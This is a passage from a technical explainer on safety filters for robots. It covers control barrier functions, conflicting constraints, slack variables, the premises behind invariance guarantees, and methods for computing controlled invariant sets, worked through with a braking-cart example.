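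The designer therefore has to prove the part of the definition that says "there is some u in U". *V-OCBF* (2025), a paper on learning barrier functions from recorded data, notes that the standard guarantees generally assume unlimited actuation. Wabersich and colleagues describe finding valid barrier functions for robots with limited inputs as an open research question. One approach is to build h from a backup policy already known to respect those limits. If a designer only writes down a plausible h and passes the inequality to a solver, h is still an unproven candidate barrier function, and the designer may discover its defects when the solver finds no solution.

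### Two safe sets with no shared action

Suppose the cart must also keep moving at 1 m/s or more, perhaps because another vehicle is following it. The kernel for this rule alone contains every state with v ≥ 1, since the cart can coast. The kernel for the wall rule alone is d ≥ v². Many states belong to both kernels, but no state is viable under both rules together, because a cart that never slows below 1 m/s eventually hits the wall, like the earlier cart that was unable to slow below that speed.

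This problem doesn't appear at first in a filter that combines the two lists of permitted actions. Suppose the cart starts 25 metres from the wall and coasts at 1 m/s. Both lists permit coasting for 24.5 seconds. Half a metre from the wall, the wall rule permits only braking and the speed rule permits everything except braking, so the filter has no action left, even though the cart has never left either kernel.

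Each kernel guarantees that some action keeps the cart inside it, but the two kernels can require different actions. The union of controlled invariant sets is controlled invariant, but their intersection need not be. The designer therefore has to start the deletion method from the set of states that satisfy all the rules at once. For the cart, this set is d ≥ 0 and v ≥ 1. Each round of deletion raises the required distance at 1 m/s by half a metre, so every state is eventually deleted and the joint kernel is empty. In safety games, the combined rule is called unrealizable.

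The joint kernel lies inside the intersection of the separate kernels, since a state from which the robot can obey all the rules forever is viable under each one. The joint kernel equals the intersection if a single policy keeps the robot inside every separate kernel. *SOS Construction of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2023) calls this the control-sharing property.

Rules of the same kind can conflict too. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) gives the example of a robot heading into a corner between two walls. It can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² forwards or backwards and, independently, at up to 1 m/s² sideways. If the walls meet at a right angle, the example puts the robot 25 centimetres from the corner, moving at 1 m/s. The robot can just avoid either wall alone by braking and swerving away from it at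 full strength, so it is on the boundary of both safe sets. But the push away from one wall runs parallel to the other, so it doesn't slow the robot's approach to that one, and stopping in a straight line takes 50 centimetres. The robot will therefore hit a wall, even though each barrier function is valid on its own.

Their remedy is to design each barrier function as if the robot's actuators were weaker than they are. If the rules' corrections don't work against each other, as in this right-angled corner, the capacity held in reserve is enough to satisfy all the rules at once. In a sharper corner, pushing away from one wall drives the robot towards the other. For such cases, an algorithm removes the remaining bad states by checking where the boundaries of the sets meet. The resulting set is generally smaller than the joint kernel, but the quadratic program has a solution at every state in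 it.

### When barrier constraints and actuator limits are compatible

If the action is a single number, as it is for the cart, each barrier condition sets a lower or an upper limit on it, and the actuator adds its own limits. The program has a solution exactly when the highest lower limit is no greater than the lowest upper limit. At 1 m/s with γ = 1, the speed rule requires a ≥ 0 and the wall rule requires a ≤ 2(h - 1). Within 1.25 metres of the wall, 2(h - 1) is negative, so the program has no solution.

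Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, extend this test to robots with several inputs. They consider linear dynamics and safety rules that are linear in the state. Rules that depend on the same weighted combination of inputs form a family, and each family restricts its combination to one interval. If the combinations are independent and the actuators can set each one separately within its own range, the program has a solution exactly when every interval overlaps the range for its combination. This condition is a finite list of linear inequalities in the state. A designer can use a linear program to check them over a whole region before the robot runs. The same linear program can choose the final gains, which limit how fast the margins may shrink.

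Their first example is a cart-like system with position x₁, velocity x₂ and acceleration u between -2 and 2, under five rules. One rule, x₁ + x₂ + 1 ≥ 0, requires the system to stay at least one second away from the position -1 at its current velocity. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = -2.8 the system obeys all five rules, but with a gain of 1 the barrier condition for this rule requires u ≥ 2.6. This exceeds the maximum acceleration of 2, so the quadratic program has no solution.

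The state is nevertheless viable. Under full braking, x₁ + x₂ + 1 falls from 0.2 to 0.04 and then rises again, and the system comes to rest without breaking any of the five rules. The barrier condition failed because its low gain required too slow an approach to the boundary. A gain of 4 would make the condition achievable at this state.

Raising the gain doesn't help everywhere. At x₁ = 2.5 and x₂ = -3.5, the margin x₁ + x₂ + 1 is exactly zero, so multiplying it by a larger gain doesn't loosen the condition. The condition requires u ≥ 3.5, and even under full braking the system breaks the rule immediately. Mousavi and colleagues call such cases gain-independent obstructions. If the set is bounded and all rules share one final gain, their test finds every obstruction by checking only the set's corners. If there are no obstructions, the test gives the smallest gain that works.

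In the example, halving the first gain of the two rules that limit position shrank the set and removed the obstruction. This in effect doubled the time gap that the system must keep from each position limit. On the smaller set, any common final gain of at least 7/19 works, and the example uses 0.4. As long as the linear model is exact, the filter then provably has a solution at every later moment from any starting state in the set.

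A second example has a single rule, to stay outside the ellipse x₁² - x₁x₂ + x₂² = 1, and no limit on the input. Such a program can still fail, but only at states where the input has no immediate effect on h, because there the drift alone must satisfy the condition. For this ellipse, the drift satisfies it for every positive gain. If the ellipse is tilted the other way, with +x₁x₂ in place of -x₁x₂, h falls at a rate of 1 at some boundary point whatever the input, so no gain works. Mousavi and colleagues warn that testing several such rules one at a time does not show that they can all be satisfied together.

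They also simulated an aircraft that had to limit its roll rate, sideslip angle and sideways load using two control inputs. The limits on sideslip and load both constrain the rudder command, so the upper and lower limits on all three quantities reduce to two intervals. A filter that enforced only the roll rate and sideslip limits kept both quantities within bounds, but the load reached 0.00975 g against a limit of 0.008 g. A filter that enforced all three limits kept the load below 0.0078 g. The simulation was nonlinear, but the proof covers only the linear model.

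### What a slack variable reveals

As in MPC, engineers often soften the barrier condition with a slack variable s ≥ 0:

minimise ½‖u - u_proposed‖² + ρs²

subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ -γh(x) - s.

This program always has a solution, since a large enough s satisfies the constraint for any u. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that the resulting action is not guaranteed to be safe. When s is positive, the action violates the original barrier condition, so the invariance proof does not apply at that moment.

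The slack can be positive even when the original program has a solution. Derajić explains that a quadratic penalty generally leaves a little slack whenever the condition forces a correction. When the cart is 2 metres from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, for example, the filter should change coasting to a = -1. With slack the constraint becomes a ≤ -1 + s, and the optimal slack is s = 1/(1 + 2ρ). With ρ = 10, the slack is about 0.05 and the cart brakes at 0.95 m/s² instead of 1, although it could easily have braked harder. To find out whether a solution exists, the designer has to solve the program without slack or minimise the slack on its own.

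Even when slack is unavoidable, the robot may still be able to stay within its limits. In the first example from Mousavi and colleagues, the system needs a slack of at least 0.6 at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = -2.8, yet full braking keeps it within every limit. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore reports how often and by how much its filter relaxed the condition separately from how often the robot broke a rule.

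Zero slack is reassuring only if h is valid and the rules are compatible. A cart coasting towards the wall under the minimum-speed rule needs no slack until it is close to the wall, although a conflict was unavoidable from the start. V-OCBF reports that slack stayed close to zero throughout its experiments. This is evidence about the states the robots visited, but not a proof for the rest of the set. Repeated slack is more informative. *Constrained Flow Matching via Lagrangian Dual Flows* (2026), which applies barrier conditions to generative models rather than robots, treats the need for slack as a sign that the function is not a true CBF. In all of its examples, the conditions became impossible to satisfy at some point.

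Errors in the model can also make slack necessary. In *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026), wind and currents push robot boats closer together than the model predicts. The filter adds slack only to the constraints that make the program infeasible, and it penalizes that slack heavily so that the boats move apart quickly.

When two rules conflict, the designer can choose which one may be broken by adding slack only to that rule. If the cart's wall rule stays hard and only the minimum-speed rule has slack, the program has a solution from every state in the wall rule's kernel. The cart coasts at 1 m/s until it is half a metre from the wall, then brakes and stops 25 centimetres short. It breaks the speed rule from then on, and the slack measures by how much.

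## What the guarantee assumes

A proof that a safe action exists is a proof about a model. To apply it to a real robot, an engineer has to accept six further premises. For a controlled invariant set C inside a constraint set K, they are:

1. Start: the robot is in C when the filter takes over.
2. Model: the model allows every transition that can really occur, including what happens between samples.
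3. State: the filter knows which state the robot is in.
4. Surroundings: the rules and the objects around the robot change only as the model allows.
5. Time: the filter's answer reaches the motors before the robot needs it.
6. Harm: every state that does real harm lies outside K.

If all six premises hold, the robot always has an action that keeps it from harm, and the filter finds it. The proof that the robot stays in K is by induction. The premise about the start establishes the base case, and the premises about the model, state, surroundings and time support the inductive step. The premise about harm then ensures that the robot does no damage while it is in K.

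Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, relate the guarantee to industrial safety standards, which estimate risk by multiplying several factors. One factor is the probability that a critical event can't be controlled. A safety filter would reduce this probability to zero if the designer knew the harmful states, disturbances and inputs completely and the robot measured its state accurately. In practice, a filter can lower the probability but not eliminate it.

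### Starting inside the set

If the first state is outside C, the induction has no base case. For example, if an operator switches on the filter when the cart is 3.75 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s, the filter cannot prevent a collision.

A humanoid robot that operates electrical switches by remote control nearly had a similar problem. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that keeps the robot's tool at least 5 centimetres from the switch next to the target. When the tool reaches this limit, the arm returns to its initial pose. At one position considered for the robot, the initial pose was 4.92 centimetres from the neighbouring switch, so returning to it would not have restored the required distance. Moving the robot back by about 18.6 centimetres solved this but put one of the target switches out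 of reach. Checking that the initial pose is safe is usually easy, but the check can rule out positions that the task requires.

### A model that covers every transition

The filter picks an action because the model predicts that the next state will be in C. If the robot moves differently from the prediction, the next state may be outside C. Gurriet (2020), in *Applied Safety Critical Control*, demonstrated this on a Segway with a third wheel, which drove back and forth along a line and had to stay within 3 metres of its starting point. A filter designed for a mass of 70 to 75 kilograms kept the empty vehicle within its limits but failed when it carried a 57-kilogram load. A filter designed for 70 to 130 kilograms worked in both cases.

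The model must also cover the time between samples. The cart only moves forwards, so if it hasn't reached the wall by the end of a step, it didn't reach it during the step. But a drone that flies at 10 m/s and checks its position every tenth of a second travels a metre between checks, so it can hit a thin pole even if it is clear of the pole at both checks.

Gurriet's remedy is to choose an action that is safe at every state the robot could reach before the next action takes effect. The Segway stayed in a set designed for a control loop of 0.01 seconds when the loop ran at least that fast, but left it when the loop took 0.1 seconds. With a set designed for 0.1 seconds, the Segway stayed inside at every loop rate tested. But the longer the interval between actions, the fewer actions meet this requirement.

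Some errors come from deliberate simplification. Linear models of a quadrotor's rotation, for example, are accurate only for small angles. In *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics*, Pordal, Sharifi and BaniAsad (2026) calculated how much a linear model can differ from the full equations at angles up to a chosen maximum. They then built an invariant set that allows for this difference, and in simulation the quadrotor stayed within its angle limit.

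### One action for every disturbance

Hobbs and colleagues explain that the general fix is a model that allows several next states instead of one. Let W be a bounded set of disturbances. A set C is robust controlled invariant if every state in C has a single action that keeps the next state in C for every disturbance in W. This is the condition for a safety game in which the robot moves first. Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, trace the definition to Bertsekas. The induction still works as long as the real disturbance is always in W.

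Suppose a tailwind can carry the moving cart up to an extra quarter metre per step. Braking from top speed takes four steps, so the cart needs 5 metres to stop instead of 4. If the same wind can also push the cart when it is at rest, no distance is enough, because the cart can't reverse and the wind can keep pushing it until it hits the wall. The largest robust controlled invariant set is then empty.

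For linear systems, Trodden and colleagues derive formulas for disturbance sizes at which no robust controlled invariant set can exist. To see why there is a limit, suppose an error x becomes 2x + u + w at each step, where the action u is between -1 and 1 and the disturbance w is between -W and W. Whatever the controller does, the disturbance can make the size of the error at least W. The next step doubles this to 2W, the action can cancel at most 1, and another disturbance can add W, giving 3W - 1. If W is greater than 1/2, this is more than W, and the disturbance can make the error grow without bound. No bounded set is then robust controlled invariant, however wide the limits on x. A designer can use such results to decide how powerful a robot's motors need to be.

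### How wide the bound should be

Critics of worst-case methods can object that any disturbance bound W is either too wide or too narrow. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) explain in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* that a wide bound can leave a small or even empty safe set, while the real disturbance may exceed a narrow bound and invalidate the guarantee.

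No bound removes the uncertainty, but a robot can monitor some of the conditions the guarantee depends on while it runs. Fisac and colleagues tested this with a small quadrotor flying near the floor. Its filter allowed for unmodelled vertical accelerations of up to 2 m/s². During the flight, they switched on a fan whose effect was stronger closer to the floor. Without monitoring, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. They then repeated the test with a monitor that compared the measured disturbance with the bound. This time the quadrotor climbed away and avoided the affected region for the rest of the flight. It stayed safe but did not follow the lowest parts of its planned path.

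Monitoring helps only if the warning comes while the robot still has a safe action. Fisac and colleagues prove that if the disturbance is strictly inside its bound, it will stay there for at least a short time that they can calculate from the margin and the robot's maximum speed. The proof assumes that the disturbance depends only on the robot's state and changes gradually from one state to another. Switching on a fan violates this assumption, so the theorem does not cover the successful flight, although the flight is encouraging experimental evidence.

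Some faults are invisible until the robot needs the faulty part. If the cart's brakes have lost half their strength, it needs 8 metres to stop from top speed. If the filter first brakes with 4 metres left, the fault appears too late for the cart to stop in time. A half-second brake test with 10 metres left would reveal the fault while the cart still has enough room to stop.

The monitor can also adjust the bound. *When World Models Lie* describes a 2026 method that makes a filter more cautious when a learned model's recent predictions have been wrong. But a bound estimated from data gives a weaker guarantee than a known one. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) describes this difference for robot arms. If the designer knows how fast the disturbance can change, the safe set is certain to be invariant. If a program estimates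 this rate from recent data, the set is invariant only with a chosen probability, and only if those data are representative of what comes next.

### Knowing the state

Controlled invariance guarantees a safe action for each state, but a sensor reading may be consistent with several states, and there may be no single action that is safe in all of them. For example, a robot that is too close to a post to stop has to swerve around it. It can pass on the left if it is slightly left of centre, or on the right if it is slightly right. If its sensor readings don't show which side it is on, no action is certain to avoid the post.

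The cart's problem is easier because braking is safe from every moving state in its kernel, so measurement errors only affect when it may coast or accelerate. At top speed it may coast if the wall is at least 6 metres away, so if the distance sensor can read 25 centimetres too high, the reading must be at least 6.25 metres. A speed error of 1 m/s requires a larger margin. At an indicated 3 m/s the cart could normally coast with 3.75 metres left, but if its true speed might be 4 m/s, it needs 6 metres.

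Gurriet's filter accounts for such errors by requiring one action that is safe for every state within the error range of the estimate. In simulation, it kept an inverted pendulum inside its invariant set even though the measured state was wrong by up to 0.2. Larger errors leave a smaller set, and the guarantee no longer applies if the error exceeds the assumed range.

A robot may also deviate from the position its controller commands. In the tests of the humanoid, the tool's commanded position stayed at least 50 millimetres from the neighbouring switch, but its measured position came as close as 49.04 millimetres, probably because the arm lagged behind its commands. The tool therefore entered the 50-millimetre margin by less than a millimetre. But Liu and colleagues calculated both distances from the same camera-based model of the scene, so neither figure would reveal an error in the modelled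 position of the switch.

### When the surroundings change

A designer computes C for a particular K. If a pallet falls onto the track 3 metres ahead of a cart moving at 4 m/s, K changes and the cart can no longer avoid a collision. The cart was inside C until then, but the designer computed C without accounting for the pallet.

The usual fix for obstacles that are present but not yet visible is to treat all unseen space as occupied, which makes the robot slower. A cart whose sensor covers only 3 metres of track can't cruise at more than 2 m/s, since coasting at 3 m/s requires 3.75 metres of clear track. If the model allows pallets to land directly in front of the cart, no such rule can protect it, and the cart is safe only at rest.

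The designer can include the motion of obstacles in the model. Derajić does this by describing the robot's position relative to the obstacle, so the set of collision states stays fixed while both move. One computation then covers every obstacle of the modelled kind, but the guarantee does not apply if an obstacle moves in a way the model excludes.

Outdated information doesn't always lead to a collision. Liu and colleagues simulated a robot trying to press a button on a panel that they had rotated by 5 degrees without updating the filter's map. The robot missed the button but didn't collide with anything. With an updated map, it pressed the button safely. The researchers ran only a few of these tests, and a different rotation or layout could have had a worse result.

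### Answering in time

Suppose the filter takes one full step to compute its answer, and the cart carries out the previous command in the meantime. At 4 metres and top speed, the filter commands the cart to brake. If the previous command was to coast, the cart covers another 2 metres before it starts braking, and by then it can no longer stop in time. One step of delay therefore raises the required distance at 4 m/s from 4 metres to 6, as a single brake failure did.

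The designer can repair this by adding the pending command to the state and checking each new action from the state the cart will be in when that action takes effect. If the delay is always one step, the cart can still start braking 4 metres from the wall, but the controller has to send the command at 6 metres. The cart can no longer react to an obstacle that appears between those two points. If the delay varies, the designer must allow for the longest possible one, and the cart will often brake earlier than necessary.

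The guarantee requires a proven limit on the computing delay. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for an electric motor that needs a new command every 150 microseconds. The filter's worst-case computing time was 28.04 microseconds. The method is limited to linear systems with convex constraints, which helps keep the computation small.

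A fast solver doesn't ensure that the whole control loop runs on time. On the humanoid, the filter's optimisation took about half a millisecond on average, but the loop exceeded its planned 20 milliseconds in 461 samples. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, warns that a failure in shared power, memory or scheduling can disable both the policy and its safeguards. A separate processor reduces this risk but adds hardware. The robot also needs a default action in case the filter's answer doesn't arrive in time. The cart should brake, because repeating its last command could accelerate it into the wall.

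### Harm that the rules leave out

The robot can do damage that no rule mentions even when all the other premises hold. The cart's only rule is not to hit the wall, so its filter would allow braking that throws a fragile parcel to the floor. The induction still works, but staying in K doesn't prevent this harm.

Liu and colleagues found a similar gap when they simulated a three-fingered hand pressing a button. One version of their filter allowed any part of the hand to touch the target once pressing began. In three of nine runs, the middle finger pushed against the guard around the button. The complete version allowed only the tip of the index finger to make contact, and all nine runs were safe.

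Engineers need to find such gaps through hazard analysis before the robot runs. Hess and colleagues stress that a filter enforces the specified limits but can't verify that the list of hazards is complete. However, each added rule can shrink the invariant set, and conflicting rules can leave it empty.

### Outside the set

If a premise fails, the robot may end up outside C. Its options then depend on whether it is still in the viability kernel.

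A robot outside the kernel can't return to it without first violating a constraint. If it could return while staying in the constraint set, its current state would be viable and therefore already in the kernel. The robot may still be able to return after a temporary violation, such as exceeding a speed limit, but it can't undo a collision.

If C is smaller than the kernel, the robot can be outside C and still have a safe action. For example, the largest invariant set that respects the one-second gap requires the cart to be at least 5 metres from the wall at top speed. At 4.5 metres, the cart can no longer avoid breaking the one-second rule, but if it brakes, it stops half a metre from the wall, back in the set.

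Nagumo's condition can't guide the robot back to the set because, as Gurriet points out, it isn't defined outside the set. The control barrier function condition is still defined there, where h is negative, and requires h to increase, which would bring the robot back towards the set. But an action that achieves this may not exist. For the cart with h = D - V²/(2b), even full braking only keeps h constant, so a moving cart outside the kernel can't satisfy the condition.

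Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues prove that recovery is possible under a stronger assumption. They use two invariant sets, one inside the other, and design the outer one to withstand an artificial disturbance. The control capacity reserved for this disturbance is enough to bring the robot back towards the inner set from anywhere in the outer one, but the guarantee does not extend beyond the outer set. A physical margin can also give the robot time to recover. In Derajić's hardware tests, the barrier value briefly became negative, but the margin prevented a collision while the filter made the value positive again.

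When a robot can no longer avoid violating its constraints, it can only choose among violations. Two metres from the wall at 4 m/s, the cart will crash whatever it does. It hits the wall at 4 m/s if it coasts, and at about 2.8 m/s, with half the kinetic energy, if it brakes. The viability kernel doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, so the designer has to add a preference for the gentler crash. When the filter had no solution on the overloaded Segway, Gurriet's program drove the motors against the direction of travel, at almost full current except at very low speeds.

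The best fallback depends on the machine. The humanoid's arm holds its position when the filter can't find an acceptable command. In one test, the tool moved past the edge of the modelled switch into a position that the filter's geometry check couldn't handle. Because the arm then stayed still, the check kept failing for 61 seconds, until the operator ordered the arm to return.

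## What it costs to compute these sets, and shapes that make it cheaper

A filter can only enforce a controlled invariant set that someone has computed. For the cart, the calculation fits in a small table, but for a robot arm with six joints, the same calculation on a reasonably fine grid would take millions of years. Designers therefore settle for a smaller set with a simple shape, or use special features of the robot's dynamics.

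### Why grids fail for robots with many joints

The deletion method can handle almost any robot if the designer divides the range of each state variable into intervals and treats each resulting cell as one state. The robot could be anywhere in its cell, so the program has to assume that an action can lead to every cell reachable from any point in the current one. This turns the problem into a safety game in which the environment chooses which of those cells the robot enters. The cells that survive deletion form a controlled invariant set, usually smaller than the kernel.

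An arm with six joints has twelve state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. The table shows the memory and time needed for a grid with 100 cells per axis if a computer stores one bit per cell and tests a billion cells per second.

| State variables | Cells | Memory | Time for one round of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 1.25 kilobytes | 0.01 milliseconds |
| 6 | 10¹² | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes |
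| 12 | 10²⁴ | 125 billion terabytes | 32 million years |

These times are underestimates, because each test has to try many actions. If each joint motor can apply only three torques, the arm has 3⁶ = 729 actions.

A coarser grid doesn't help much. With ten cells per axis, the arm needs only 10¹² cells, but if a joint can turn through a full circle, each cell spans 36 degrees. A single action would have to be safe for every posture in the cell, and often no such action exists. Halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by 2¹² = 4,096. Researchers call this exponential growth with the number of dimensions the curse of dimensionality.

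### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the version of the deletion method for continuous states and time. For each state, it computes how close the robot will come to breaking a rule if it acts as well as possible, rather than marking the state as kept or deleted.

Let m(x) be a margin that is non-negative in the constraint set and negative outside it. For the cart, m can be the distance D to the wall. The value function is

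J(x) = the largest value, over all ways of acting, of the smallest margin the robot ever has after starting in x.

A state x is viable if J(x) is positive, and has failed or cannot avoid failing if J(x) is negative. States where J(x) = 0 are borderline, and they are viable if some way of acting achieves this value. When there are disturbances, J(x) is calculated for the worst ones.

For the cart, J is D - V²/4, which served earlier as a control barrier function. At 4 m/s, J is 2 if the wall is 6 metres away and -2 if it is 2 metres away.

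In discrete time, without disturbances, the calculation is deletion with numbers in place of yes or no:

J₀(x) = m(x)

Jₙ₊₁(x) = the smaller of m(x) and the largest Jₙ(f(x, u)) over all actions u.

The states with Jₙ(x) ≥ 0 are exactly the set Kₙ from the deletion method. Shrinking the time step to zero turns this rule into a partial differential equation. If J(x, T) is the value over the next T seconds and f is now the rate of change of the state, then

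∂J/∂T = min(0, max over u of min over w of ∇J·f(x, u, w)), starting from J(x, 0) = m(x).

The expression after the zero is the rate at which J changes along the robot's path under the best action and the worst disturbance. If it is negative, J falls, because looking further ahead reveals a smaller margin. If it is positive, J stays the same, because moving to a better state later doesn't increase the smallest margin so far.

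Programs usually solve this equation on a grid, so the computation again grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Exploiting Structure in Safety Control* (Liu, 2024) puts the limit at about ten state variables for Hamilton-Jacobi methods and says the best discrete-time methods can barely handle more than five. A full grid for ten variables with 100 cells per axis would have 10²⁰ cells, so calculations of that size need coarser grids or a problem with special structure. *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots* (Madabushi, Harapanahalli and colleagues, 2026) still describes this growth as a major bottleneck. Neural networks can approximate J without a grid, but they introduce errors of their own.

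A grid solution of the equation also has errors. Mitchell rates its accuracy as excellent but notes that it doesn't guarantee an inner approximation. The computed J can be slightly too high, so a state with a computed value just above zero may be doomed. Other grid algorithms guarantee an inner approximation, but they need a finer grid to reach the same accuracy.

### Whether the calculation ever finishes

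On a finite grid, deletion always finishes, because each round either removes a cell or ends the calculation. With exact sets it may run forever, even for a linear system with one state variable. Suppose an error x becomes 2x + u at each step, where the controller chooses u between -1 and 1, and the rule is |x| ≤ 2. Round n of deletion leaves the set Kₙ of states with |x| ≤ 1 + 1/2ⁿ. The kernel is |x| ≤ 1, so every Kₙ still contains states from which the system will eventually break the rule.

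The calculation can also start from a small invariant set and repeatedly add the states from which some action leads into it. In the example, the set containing only 0 is invariant, because u = 0 keeps the state there. The next sets are |x| ≤ 1/2, |x| ≤ 3/4 and |x| ≤ 7/8. This calculation never finishes either, but each of these sets is controlled invariant, so the designer can stop after any round and use the result.

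In the example, the gap to the kernel halves every round. Liu proves that for linear systems with disturbances, under mild conditions, the gap shrinks exponentially. In one numerical example, the sets reached the maximal set after 16 rounds. If Liu's conditions hold and the sets of allowed states and actions are closed and bounded, deletion removes each state outside the kernel after finitely many rounds, and growth from inside reaches each state in the kernel's interior. If we run both calculations, only states exactly on the kernel's boundary can remain undecided.

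Some linear systems require no iteration. Liu gives a formula for the largest invariant set when the state variables form chains in which each variable takes the value of the next, the action sets the last one, and the limits form a box. The formula covers controllers that can see some disturbances in advance.

For nonlinear systems, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a state is viable. This holds even for systems with only two state variables that follow different linear rules in different regions. Such a system can simulate any computer program. The digits of the two variables store the program's current instruction and the memory to the left and right of its current position, and each step shifts the digits and changes one of them. If the safety rule is that the program must never halt, the starting state is viable exactly when the program runs forever, and Turing proved that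 no algorithm can decide this for all programs. The result doesn't rule out exact methods for particular nonlinear robots.

### Polytopes

A designer can restrict the search to sets with a simple shape instead of storing every cell. The table shows how many numbers are needed to describe one set of each shape for the arm with twelve state variables.

| Shape | Description | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
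| Grid | one bit per cell, 100 cells per axis | 10²⁴ |
| Polytope | a list of linear inequalities | 12 per inequality |
| Ellipsoid | xᵀPx ≤ 1 for a symmetric matrix P | 78 |
| Zonotope | a centre and a list of vectors | 12 for the centre and 12 per vector |
| Polynomial set | p(x) ≤ 0, with p of degree 4 | 1,820 |

A polytope is a region with flat faces, such as a box. If the dynamics are linear and the set of actions is convex, a designer can certify that a bounded polytope is controlled invariant by finding, for each corner, an allowed action that keeps the next state in the polytope. Every other state in the polytope is a weighted average of the corners. Taking the same weighted average of the corner actions leads to the same average of the corners' next states, which is also in the polytope.

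Kiani and Lagoa (2025), in *Robust Data-Driven Invariant Sets for Nonlinear Systems*, extend the corner test to nonlinear systems whose exact parameters are unknown. They replace the dynamics with a convex upper bound, so the condition only has to hold at the corners. They also collect all the models (choices of parameter values) that fit the recorded data and require the test to succeed for the extreme ones. There is one inequality for each combination of corner, face and extreme model. A box in twelve dimensions has 24 faces and 4,096 corners, which gives 98,304 inequalities per extreme model. Finding the extreme models also takes time that grows exponentially with the number of unknown parameters.

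Their algorithm only scales a starting polytope up or down, so a badly chosen shape gives a small set. The designer can then enlarge the set by adding new corners that pass the same test. The convex bound also becomes looser further from the origin, which can exclude viable states.

Running the full deletion method on polytopes loses less of the safe set, because each Kₙ is convex when the dynamics are linear and the limits are convex. But each round has to eliminate the action from the inequalities. This operation, called projection, can greatly increase the number of faces.

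The support vector method that Mitchell describes avoids this by using optimisation to find points on the edge of the set and joining them into a polytope. Its run time grew roughly with the square of the number of state variables, and it handled a heat-flow model with twenty. It works only for linear systems in discrete time and doesn't supply a controller. When the calculation covers a fixed number of steps, it gives an inner approximation of Kₙ, not of the kernel, so the polytope can contain states from which failure later is unavoidable.

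Mitchell also plots the run times of polytope, ellipsoid and support vector methods on a chain of integrators, a system in which each variable is the rate of change of the one before. All three methods approximate the same kernel, but with different accuracy, so the plot shows how their run times grow but not how long each takes to produce an equally good set.

Liu avoids projection by describing the set implicitly, with inequalities on a state together with a sequence of actions that eventually repeats, such as braking until the cart stops and then coasting forever. For a controllable linear system, Liu can arrange the equations so that the state depends only on a fixed number of recent inputs. Once the inputs repeat, so do the states, so finitely many inequalities cover all future time. A state belongs to the invariant set if some such sequence satisfies the inequalities, and a filter can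 check this while the robot runs.

This method produced invariant sets within 3 seconds for systems with 200 state variables, or within 5 seconds for systems with 20 variables and disturbances. These times don't show that it outperforms Hamilton-Jacobi methods, because those find the largest set for nonlinear systems, while Liu's sets are for linear systems and are generally smaller than the largest one. Without disturbances, Liu's sets approach the largest set exponentially fast as the designer allows longer sequences.

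### Ellipsoids and zonotopes

An ellipsoid needs few numbers because its shape is so restricted. To certify one for the linear system dx/dt = Ax + Bu with the controller u = Kx, the designer has to show that xᵀPx never increases on the boundary. Both P and K are unknown and multiply each other, which makes a direct search difficult. Writing Q = P⁻¹ and Y = KQ turns the condition into

AQ + QAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ is negative semidefinite,

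which is linear in Q and Y. A semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation over matrices, can then find the ellipsoid and its controller together. Pordal and colleagues computed their quadrotor's invariant set with a version of this program.

Mitchell reports that the computation required by a related ellipsoidal algorithm grew roughly with the cube of the number of state variables. Researchers have applied the algorithm to a twelve-dimensional quadrotor model. Its accuracy was only fair, while accuracy with support vectors was good.

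An ellipsoid can leave out much of the kernel, especially in high dimensions. If the kernel were a box, the largest ellipsoid inside it would fill 79% of its volume in two dimensions, 8% in six and 0.03% in twelve. The ellipsoid would still touch every face, so the robot could use almost the full range of any one variable, but not of several at once. Requiring a single linear controller to respect the motor limits everywhere in the ellipsoid can shrink it further.

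Madabushi and colleagues use ellipsoids for a simplified walking robot with a fixed controller. They start with an ellipsoid around the robot's state at the beginning of a step and compute an outer bound on the states it can reach, including the sudden change when its foot hits the ground. If the bound after one step fits inside the original ellipsoid, the robot stays near its planned gait for every later step. Their program also adjusts the controller to make this ellipsoid as large as possible. The ellipsoid is forward invariant under one controller, so it may be much smaller than the set of states from which another controller could keep the robot walking.

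A zonotope is the set of points reached from a centre by adding any multiple between -1 and 1 of each vector in a list. A linear map transforms the centre and each vector, and adding a disturbance that is also a zonotope appends its vectors to the list. Both operations take little computation even in many dimensions, so zonotopes are useful for predicting all the states a robot can reach.

To certify invariance, the program predicts where a controller takes every state in the zonotope and checks that all the resulting states are still inside it. Checking this exactly is hard in general, so programs often use a simpler test that can reject a valid set but never accepts an invalid one. *Scalable Robust Controller Synthesis for Computing Safe Sets* (Gruber, 2024) combines such predictions with convex optimisation to find large invariant sets and their controllers, and applies the resulting safety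 filter to a system with twelve state variables. Zonotopes are symmetric about their centre, so they can't closely fit a lopsided kernel like the cart's, which is narrow near the wall and wide further away.

### Sum-of-squares polynomials

Polynomials can describe curved and lopsided sets. Suppose the set is V(x) ≤ ρ, where V is a polynomial. It is invariant if V doesn't increase wherever V = ρ. Proving that a polynomial is never negative is hard in general, but it is obvious if the polynomial is a sum of squares. The designer therefore looks for a polynomial λ for which

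-dV/dt - λ(ρ - V) is a sum of squares.

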